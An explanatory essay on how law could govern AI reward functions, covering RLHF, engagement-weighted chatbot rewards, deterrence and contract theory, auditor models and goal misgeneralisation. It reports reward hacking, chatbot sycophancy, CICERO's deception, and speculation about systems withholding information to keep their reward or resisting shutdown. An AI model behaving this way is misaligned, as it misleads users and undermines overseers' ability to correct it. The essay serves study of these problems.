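# Governing AI reward functions by law: theories, standards and precedents

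## What a reward function is and where a law could act on it

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in training. Training then adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers use reward functions to build game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A law can apply after an AI system has hurt somebody or behaved in a forbidden way, but it could also apply earlier, to the reward function that helped to produce the behaviour. Whether that can work depends on how much of the behaviour the reward function controls and whether anyone outside the company can find out what it was.

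### States, actions and scores

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook on how developers train chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is what the system does in each state. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings. Training makes actions that lead to a 1 more likely, and after many rounds the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

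The designer wrote only the score, and the search for high scores produced the behaviour "heat when cold". This makes the score an attractive target for lawmakers. It also makes omissions serious. This reward leaves out the heating bill, so a policy that burns twice the fuel gets the same reward of 1.

### How a chatbot gets its score

No one can write a one-line rule that scores a message of condolence, as the designer can for the thermostat. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions as the score.

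The standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. First, the developer takes a language model that only continues text and trains it to imitate about ten thousand good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains the reward model on their choices. Finally, the chatbot answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well.

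A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the raters' choices into numbers. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either; if the scores differ by two points, the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. Flaws in the ratings also carry over into the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) with the same title as Lambert's book, describes the ratings as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for what matters.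 Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting point, to limit how far training optimises for the proxy.

The company that develops an AI system mostly decides what counts as a "better" output. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) points out that people and other AI systems grade outputs against specifications that developers typically write. The reward function of a commercial chatbot is therefore spread across a set of guidelines, thousands of human choices and a trained model, so the company could not show it to an inspector as a line of code.

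A developer can do without the reward model for mathematics and programming. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the alternative, a checking program that gives a reward only when the answer is verifiably correct. This kind of automatic grading does not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify, such as keeping someone company. A companion chatbot's score therefore has to come from opinions about its replies or from what its users do next. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that large, high-quality sets of preferences can be expensive and slow to collect. The company already logs how long people use the chatbot, by contrast.

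### A companion chatbot and the price of a minute

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend, on the reward function

R = rating + b × minutes of use.

A reward model produces the rating, and the company chooses the number b. A user writes one night that she cannot sleep. Reply A offers a sensible suggestion and wishes her good night. It earns a rating of 8 and leads to 10 minutes of use. Reply B starts a story and breaks off at the exciting part. It earns a rating of 6 and leads to 30 minutes of use.

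Reply A scores 8 + 10b and reply B scores 6 + 30b, so B scores higher when b is greater than 0.1. The number b sets how much each minute counts relative to a point of rating. At 0.1, ten extra minutes count as much as one point, so B's twenty extra minutes exactly offset its rating being two points lower.

| b | Score of A | Score of B | Share of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 27% |
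| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 73% |

The right-hand column assumes that the chatbot can give only these two replies, that both were equally likely before training, and that the company penalises drift with a strength of 2. Under those assumptions, ideal training would make the odds of B against A equal to e^((R_B − R_A)/2), where R_A and R_B are the two scores. The term for minutes affects the replies even when b is well below the threshold. At b = 0.05, reply A still scores higher, but the chatbot gives B in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent with no term for minutes.

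The threshold of 0.1 also applies only to this pair of replies and these units. For two replies rated half a point apart, with the same twenty-minute difference, the threshold would be 0.025. If the company rated replies out of 100 and gave A and B 80 and 60, their threshold would be 1. A legal cap on b would mean little unless it also fixed the rating scale.

Meta has run an experiment of much the same design. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on the predicted chance that the user would react with a heart emoji was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score was applied to its own set of prompts, so the weights did not add up on a single reply as they do in R. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent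 at a weight of 0.1 and 28 per cent at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the smaller rise in hearts is barely distinguishable from chance, though the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so farewells scored well. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. A reward for longer conversations would presumably have discouraged farewells.

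Adding a term can also weaken the existing ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, so the case does not isolate the effect of the feedback signal.

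### Three things called rewards

People debating chatbots use the word "reward" for the score in training, for what a product gives its users, and for what the company earns. The score, R, is a number that users never see, and it is the only one of the three that is a reward function in the technical sense. Users' rewards are things like a badge, a compliment, or a count of the consecutive days they have used the product. The company's reward is subscription or advertising revenue.

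A law aimed at one of them may not affect the others. If a legislature banned badges and day counters, the company could keep b at 0.2 and training would still favour reply B. If the legislature banned the term for minutes, the company could keep the badges. And a company that trained on ratings alone but charged by the minute would still have a financial reason to find other ways to lengthen conversations.

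### From revenue to the user

How a company earns revenue influences the objective it chooses. That objective shapes the training, which produces learned behaviour that affects people. Law can act at each of these points.

The influence of revenue is easy to document in the companion-chatbot industry. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the companion-chatbot company Chai Research, describes retention as the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise. Retention is the share of users who are still active some days after their first conversation. Competition may strengthen the influence of revenue. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems with weaker constraints will tend to outcompete those with stronger ones, though he rests much of the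 case on an analogy with evolution and on hypothetical stories. A law aimed at revenue would change what is profitable, for example by forbidding companion apps to charge by the minute.

Next, the company turns its commercial interest into an objective. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI characters built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, openly states the goal of raising the breadth and depth of engagement, roughly how regularly and how heavily people use the characters. A law on objectives would forbid companies from pursuing such a goal, for example by barring them from trying to increase the time children spend with chatbots, whatever technique they used.

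The reward function itself is part of training, and the simplest law at this stage would set b to zero. The Meta project shows why that might not be enough. Its main reward was a model of annotators' preferences, which did not count minutes directly, but the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict users' reactions and used two of them to select training examples. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and the other predicted a thumbs-up. The team then tested new versions on live users for a week at a time, with engagement as the primary measure of success. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised engagement, the best by 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Engagement rose even though b, read literally, was zero. A rule meant to keep engagement out of training would therefore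 have to cover the annotators' instructions, the selection of data and the choice between finished versions.

A rule about training the chatbot would not have covered Chai's system. The company trained a reward model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would keep talking, but did not use it to retrain the chatbot. Instead, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. This lengthened conversations by as much as 70 per cent. In a thirty-day test, a reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6 per cent and raised retention by 12.1 per cent. One that also predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent but raised retention by 30.3 per cent. A company that had to accept shorter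 conversations could therefore still train for return visits, and might prefer to do so.

A law could also target the learned behaviour, which the score does not completely determine. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) calls for more research on how objectives relate to learned behaviour, including when two reward functions lead to different policies. A law could regulate behaviour without referring to the score, for example by prohibiting a companion chatbot from pleading with a user who has said goodbye.

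A law could act at the end of the chain, where people are affected, by making the company pay for harm that a user can prove. This comes closest to what the law is meant to prevent, but it acts only after the harm has happened, and the user would have to trace her lost sleep or her dependence back through thousands of replies. A rule on b avoids that burden of proof but relies on a forecast of harm. It would treat the thirty minutes that follow reply B as a danger even though they may do a lonely person good.

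### Governing the reward and teaching the law

Separate research aims to make AI systems themselves act lawfully. *Normative active inference* (2025) distinguishes "actor" governance, which concerns the companies that provide and deploy AI, from "agent" governance, which concerns the software's conduct. Kolt and colleagues similarly distinguish legal regulation from what they call legal alignment, the use of legal rules and methods in designing and operating AI systems.

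In the chatbot example, a statute that sets b to zero binds the company, and the chatbot itself need not encode the statute. The company could teach the chatbot the law by, for instance, grading its replies against consumer law during training, so that a false statement about the subscription price gets a low score. A statute could combine the two approaches by ordering the company to add such a grade to R.

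*Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that AI systems should be taught the law because any explicit reward function leaves out relevant goals. This is a serious objection to a legislature writing the whole reward function. It has less force against a law that removes one term, because legislators can decide that minutes of use should not count towards good company without fully defining good company.

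## Why rewards steer behaviour: accounts from economics and law

Long before chatbots existed, economists and lawyers studied how rewards and penalties change the conduct of people and firms. A law on reward functions would bind a firm and, through the firm, change its software, so these theories would have to hold for both firms and software.

### Deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a calculation. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, summarise his offender as someone who weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. In symbols, the offender breaks the rule when

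g > p × s,

where g is the gain, p the probability of a sanction and s its size.

Suppose a statute forbids companies to reward companion chatbots for minutes of use, and one company would earn an extra $2 million by ignoring it. If the regulator catches one offender in ten and fines each $10 million, the expected fine is only $1 million, so the company still expects to gain $1 million by breaking the law. To deter this company, the regulator must raise the fine above $20 million or catch more than one offender in five. Raising the fine has no effect on a start-up with only $5 million to lose, so the regulator can deter it only by catching more than two offenders in five.

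The same arithmetic works inside training, where nobody calculates anything. Take the companion chatbot with the weight on minutes, b, at 0.2. Reply A, the sensible suggestion, scores 10, and reply B, the unfinished story, scores 12. Suppose the company now audits one training reply in ten and takes F points off any audited reply that uses a cliffhanger to keep the user awake. The average score of B falls to 12 − 0.1F. With the same assumptions as before about the starting point and the penalty for drift, the results are these:

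| F | Average score of B | Share of B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 8 | 27% |
| 60 | 6 | 12% |

Becker's offender stops offending as soon as the expected penalty, p × s, exceeds the gain, g. Training instead shifts the mix of replies gradually. At F = 20, where the penalty exactly cancels B's advantage, the chatbot still gives B half the time. Agarwal and colleagues say that a training signal "incentivises" a behaviour if it makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

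In 1974, Becker and another economist, George Stigler, pointed out that enforcers respond to payoffs too. They proposed rewarding enforcers well enough that colluding with offenders would not be worthwhile. In AI training, the enforcer may be a contractor who rates replies, or a second model. A contractor paid by the reply has little reason to read a long one to the end. If contractors skip the endings, the audit in the example above would catch fewer than one cliffhanger in ten.

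### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows things the principal does not, such as how hard he worked. If every relevant fact were public and agreements cost nothing to write and enforce, the two could agree on terms that fully aligned their interests. When some information is hidden, full alignment is sometimes still possible but generally is not, according to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019).

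Principals often pay for results, but this goes wrong when they can measure only some of the results they care about. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this mistake in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the economics of an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result, it can be better to pay less than one could for the measured task, because paying a lot for it distorts effort on the unmeasured one.

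A case simpler than Holmström and Milgrom's shows why. A tutor puts x units of effort into drilling pupils for a test and y units into explaining the subject. The school can measure the drilling through test results and pays a bonus of w per unit. It cannot measure the explaining. Let the tutor's satisfaction be

(6 + w)x + 6y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy.

The two sixes stand for her own liking for each kind of work. The squared terms are fatigue, and the last term means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. She adds effort to each task until one more unit would gain her nothing, which happens when

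6 + w = x + ½y and 6 = y + ½x.

Solving the two equations gives x = 4 + 4w/3 and y = 4 − 2w/3. Suppose also that the pupils' benefit is x times y, because drill is useless without understanding, and understanding fades without practice.

| Bonus w | Drilling x | Explaining y | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because the tutor does more work in total. At a bonus of 3 the pupils are back where they started, although drilling has doubled. At 6 she has stopped explaining and they learn nothing of use. A school that looked only at its test results would see an improvement at every step and might well raise the bonus again. (The table leaves out the cost of the bonus, which the school could recover by lowering the basic salary.)

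A reward for minutes of use resembles the bonus for drilling. Meta's experiment, in which helpfulness fell as hearts rose, resembles it only loosely, because helpfulness was itself a measured part of that reward. Holmström and Milgrom's point concerns qualities that the reward does not measure, and an experiment would need some other way to judge them.

Unlike a chatbot in training, the tutor likes explaining, so she does it even without a bonus. The chatbot's nearest equivalent to this liking is the penalty for drift, which to some extent preserves good habits that nobody scores. If a company weakened this penalty but kept b the same, it would therefore get more of reply B, and a regulator who inspected only the terms of the reward would miss the change.

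The model is also an argument against requiring companies to add a measured safety term to their reward functions. If a statute required them to reward a chatbot each time it recited a helpline number, training would favour reciting the number, and the chatbot might listen less to the person who needed it.

### A contract that cannot cover everything

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. The ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. No real contract does this. People cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some terms would be pointless because no court could verify whether the parties had kept them. Parties may also leave a matter open because they expect to know more later, or keep quiet about it for tactical reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each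 of these reasons. Designers overlook situations or decide that covering them is not worth the engineering effort. They do not know how to train for some qualities, and they postpone others until they have seen the system at work. Misspecified rewards are therefore to be expected even from careful designers, as gaps are in contracts drafted by careful lawyers.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded for each box it moves. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward subtracts nothing for breakage. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows that courts and social norms add implied terms to the written contract. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers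 may hear of it, and she may feel ashamed.

A longer list of prohibited breakages would not solve the problem, because whether a breakage is acceptable depends on the circumstances. Nobody would mind about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, but those same patients might mind very much if the vase were sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn and give those actions a negative weight. They concede that outside penalties, such as damages or lost business, seem hard to transfer to an AI system. They see more promise in imitating the way people internalise disapproval, which Adam Smith described in 1759 as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an impartial spectator.

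For the companion chatbot, this could mean a grader that estimates whether people would object to a reply. If the user had mentioned an exam at eight the next morning, the grader could mark down the cliffhanger even though no one had written a rule about exams. An obvious weakness is that the grader would also be a trained model, with its own gaps. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test such a system.

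The comparison also shows a problem of timing. A court fills a gap in a contract after the vase has broken, when it can hear what the boxes contained and who owned the vase. Training needs an immediate score for each of millions of replies. If a legislature told companies to reward only "reasonable" attempts to prolong a conversation, later lawsuits alone could not settle what "reasonable" means. In practice, the company would have to turn the word into scores beforehand.

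The box-carrying robot does not resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic, meaning that it does well on its stated reward at the expense of what people value. A strongly strategic system would act to keep its reward, for instance by withholding information from designers who planned to change it. Economists see a similar problem in renegotiation, where a party with a favourable contract has to be compensated for giving it up. The paper suggests that people might have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system in the same way, but calls this speculative because nobody knows whether such systems will appear.

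### Whether the law can deter the system itself

In all these cases the law acts on the company, and the company changes the training. Some scholars propose that the law also act on AI systems directly, by fining them or seizing their assets. They mostly mean AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that bonuses and fines would steer AI agents as they steer people. These incentives work on people because people have interests of their own. An AI agent need not value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter it. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could perhaps train an agent to value its own resources, but Kolt warns that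 this would create a conflict of interest with the user, which is the problem that agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas incentives address motivation. A customer-service agent that misstates a refund policy in an unfamiliar case needs better training, and fining it would achieve nothing. This objection depends on how capable the systems are. Kolt was writing around January 2025, when OpenAI released its first agent. A year later, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites systems that completed software tasks which take experts nearly five hours. As agents improve, incompetence presumably explains a smaller share of the harm, so the disagreement about motives becomes more important.

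Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, and that a legal penalty would be one more cost. An agent tries another software tool when one fails, for example, and moves its work elsewhere when a computer is too slow. It would not have to value money for its own sake to respond to a penalty, because money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, and losing them would get in the way. Arbel and colleagues do not assume that AI systems are conscious or feel fear. They say a system "wants" something only in the sense that it behaves in ways that tend to bring that thing about.

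They also think suing the owner is not enough. Owners may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, and even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people, a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable would be perverse, since the employee is best placed to prevent the murders.

Kolt and Arbel's group seem to agree that a fine can deter an AI system only if the system has some use for what the fine takes away. Kolt thinks systems have no such use by default and that giving them one would be dangerous, while Arbel and colleagues think it comes with pursuing goals over time. If they are right, the conflict of interest that Kolt fears will also arise in systems that pursue such goals, whether or not anyone ever fines them. A related worry is that a misaligned system might build up resources and then turn on people. Arbel and colleagues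 reply that the law can at least monitor and confiscate what a system holds openly, and they expect that a lawful way to acquire assets would make breaking the law less attractive.

Even a system that responds to penalties is deterred only if the penalty falls on the right target. The article describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to punish them as a unit. AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. One request may start seventeen copies of a model and several smaller models, some of which no longer exist by the time anyone complains. To choose the right target, a court would have to know which of them shared a goal.

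Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its legally recognised acts would carry a digital certificate. The AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any other system might waste the money or break the law at the company's expense. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues predict that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and damages would deter them as they deter ordinary companies.

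This proposal depends on stable goals more than any other in the dispute, as its proponents acknowledge, because a penalty works only on an entity with lasting, coherent goals. A chatbot whose goal ends with the conversation loses nothing when a court empties an account the following year. The market that is supposed to produce entities with lasting goals does not exist yet. The article offers sceptics an online simulation in which language models face changing legal payoffs. This can show that a model takes account of penalties it reads about, but not that it would keep the same goal across many tasks or that a real seizure would change its later behaviour.

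In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that a developer can write legal sanctions into an AI system's objective, so that conduct the law would punish earns a negative reward. This meets Lemley and Casey's condition for deterring a robot, that its algorithm must take the penalty into account. The system needs no money of its own, and Boeglin is sceptical about making AI systems legal persons. The approach works only if the penalty outweighs the reward for misbehaving. Boeglin's example is CICERO, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta had trained it to be honest, but the rewards for winning were apparently strong enough to overcome that training. He suggests that CICERO might have stayed honest if winning by deception had earned it no reward.

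Cancelling the reward for a dishonest win corresponds to disgorgement, the legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. Under Becker's formula, this removes the advantage of cheating only if the training process detects every dishonest win. If it detects one in ten, nine-tenths of the expected gain remains, and the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to remove the advantage. Boeglin mentions punitive damages, which leave wrongdoers worse off than if they had obeyed the law, as a model for stronger negative rewards.

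### When the enforcer is also a trained system

With millions of replies to check, a company would probably give much of the detection work to another AI model. Kolt considers this promising but perilous, because the monitoring model can fail in the same ways as the one it monitors. Agarwal and colleagues analyse such a pair as a game. A model they call the solver produces answers, and an auditor decides which of them to check. The solver gains an extra Ω from a bad answer, for example because a confident guess sounds persuasive. If the auditor checks, a good answer earns the solver r_A and a bad one r_M, which is lower. Unchecked answers earn r_A. The solver does better with good answers when

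p_audit × (r_A − r_M) > Ω,

which is Becker's formula again. The auditor, for its part, earns r_catch for finding a bad answer, loses r_fp for flagging a good one, and pays r_audit for every check. The two are in balance, with neither able to gain by changing its behaviour alone, when

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

share of answers audited = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Suppose Ω is 1, the gap between r_A and r_M is 5, and the auditor earns 10 for a catch but loses 2 for a false alarm and 1 for every check. Then 75 per cent of answers are good, and the auditor checks 20 per cent of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty gap to 10 leaves the share of good answers at 75 per cent and cuts the share audited to 10 per cent, because the heavier penalty only makes checking less worthwhile. To get more good answers in equilibrium, the designer has to change the auditor's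 payoffs, in line with Becker and Stigler's advice about paying enforcers. Raising the reward for a catch to 20 brings the share of good answers to 86 per cent.

However, the balance is not stable, and training may not reach it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver was a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which either wrote a program for a problem or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each round of training, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the solver and auditor had done on separate problems.

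The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent over 80 rounds. It stayed near 60 per cent with fixed rewards or when the solver was trained alone. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver was wrong on 56.75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a version with a fixed reward for correctness. But it also declined to answer far more often there, and it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward version. The experiment used one training run per method, so chance may explain some of the differences, and coding is an unusually easy setting because tests can show whether a program works.

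The rewards changed the solver itself during training, so the result does not depend on the solver having stable goals, or any goals. For the same reason, it is not evidence that a fine or a seizure would affect a finished system, as the A-corp proposal requires. It is more relevant to Boeglin's suggestion, and to any statute that would make companies penalise a behaviour in training. Such a statute would work only if the trained behaviour carried over into use, where the system receives no rewards. It would also have to address how companies reward their checkers, because in this model a heavier penalty on the chatbot alone can reduce checking without changing the chatbot's conduct.

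## What a trained system learns from its reward

A statute that sets the weight on minutes, b, to zero will change what the chatbot does only if the term for minutes affects its behaviour, as it did in the examples so far. But some terms in a reward function have no effect on behaviour, and some harmful behaviour doesn't come from any term that a legislature could remove.

### Terms that cancel out

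If a system starts by acting at random and receives a reward only at the end of a long task, it may take a very long time to reach that reward. Developers therefore often add extra rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. Careless shaping can spoil the training. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

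Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with numbers. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Subtracting 3 points for every move back fixes this. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

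Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. They give each state a number Φ, its potential, and replace the reward R for a move with

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

Training multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. According to the theorem, the same policies are best under R and R′.

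This is because most of the potentials cancel when the extra points are added up over a whole task. With γ at 1, the first move adds Φ(second state) − Φ(first state), the next adds Φ(third state) − Φ(second state), and so on. Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the last state always has a potential of zero, the total changes by the same amount whatever the system did, so the ranking of its options stays the same. With γ below 1, the potentials in the middle still cancel because the discount shrinks both appearances of each one equally.

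Suppose the potential of a companion chatbot's conversation is b times the minutes it has lasted so far, and zero once it is over. The chatbot gains b for every minute and loses the whole sum when the conversation ends. At b = 0.2, reply A, the sensible suggestion, scores 8 + 2 − 2 = 8, and reply B, the unfinished story, scores 6 + 6 − 6 = 6. These totals equal the ratings, so the chatbot learns what it would have learned from the ratings alone, although an inspector reading the code would find a reward for every minute of use.

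The result depends on training that adds up the reward over the whole conversation. If the company credits each reply with the minutes that follow it and leaves out the final deduction, the scores are the same as under the original R, and the chatbot learns to tell unfinished stories. If the company instead subtracts the deduction from the score of whichever reply came last, a "good night" after an hour loses 12 points, and the chatbot learns to avoid farewells. An inspector would therefore need to know how training assigns rewards to replies, because the formula alone is not enough to determine whether the term is harmless.

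Ng and colleagues also proved that their condition is necessary. Unless one knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best. Adding a term for minutes with no deduction at the end is such a change. Shaping can shorten learning considerably, so a company that stops training early may get different chatbots from two reward functions that are equivalent under the theorem.

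### Inferring the reward from behaviour

A regulator without access to the code might try to infer the reward function from what the chatbot does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the limits of this inference. It treats a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward function into something observable, such as a record of behaviour or a ranking of outcomes. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that evidence can show which of the two reward functions produced it, so the reward function is only partially identifiable.

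Suppose a user asks the companion chatbot for a bedtime story. Reply C tells a good one, earns a rating of 8 and leads to 30 minutes of use. Reply D is a two-line summary that earns a 6 and leads to 10 minutes, so here the better reply also leads to longer use. The table compares four reward functions on this choice and the earlier one between A and B, with the same assumptions as before about the starting point and the penalty for drift.

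| Reward function | Share of C (against D) | Share of B (against A) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 73% | 27% |
| Rating + 0.2 × minutes | 95% | 73% |
| 3 × rating | 95% | 5% |
| Rating + 0.2 × minutes, with the minutes deducted at the end | 73% | 27% |

A regulator who saw only requests for stories, and found reply C in 95 per cent of them, might conclude that the company was rewarding minutes. But a company that rewarded only ratings, and counted each point three times, would produce the same records. Conversations like the one about sleeplessness distinguish the two companies, because there the longer reply is the worse one, but no conversation distinguishes the top row from the bottom row.

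Other differences stay hidden because the situation that would expose them never comes up. Skalse and colleagues point out that a designer can change the reward for an impossible event in any way without affecting behaviour. A company could award fifty points for selling a subscription to a child, and its records would not show this as long as its app had no child users. If the company later opened the app to children and continued training, the difference would begin to affect the system's behaviour.

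How much this ambiguity hampers a regulator depends on what the statute forbids. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless when every reward function that fits the evidence gives the same result in the intended use. If the statute forbids a system from pleading with users who want to leave, the regulator can count the pleas and ignore the reward function. If it forbids rewarding the system for the minutes people spend using it, the system's behaviour can raise suspicion but will often fall short of proof, and the regulator will need the company's documents or code.

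### A coin at the end of the level

Knowing the reward function is not enough to know what a system has learned from it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural networks and a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The game generates new levels endlessly, so the network cannot memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

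The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as fetching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward function scored.

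A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily an outcome figure can make the failure look like partial success. Its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may come only from the standard agent's better dodging of monsters and lava. In one level the standard agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it endlessly, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by another method went back for the coin in the same situation.

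The reward function in these experiments had no flaw for a regulator to correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking. Under their definition, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way consistent with some other goal. It need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything.

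They also found the effect without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters in a sum and then gave the answer. When they followed these with "6 + 2", Gopher asked what 6 was. The examples fitted asking only for missing values and always asking something first equally well.

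When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin, though the reward function was unchanged. The companion chatbot could also learn the wrong habit. If a company set b to zero but trained mostly on requests for stories, where the better reply is also the longer one, the chatbot could learn either to give good replies or to keep people talking, and both habits would score well. They would score differently in conversations with sleepless users, but a statute that dealt only with b would leave the company free to omit those conversations from training. The 2 per cent figure suggests that a small number of such conversations might be enough, but a video game is a weak basis for a legal minimum.

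### Training on thumbs-up

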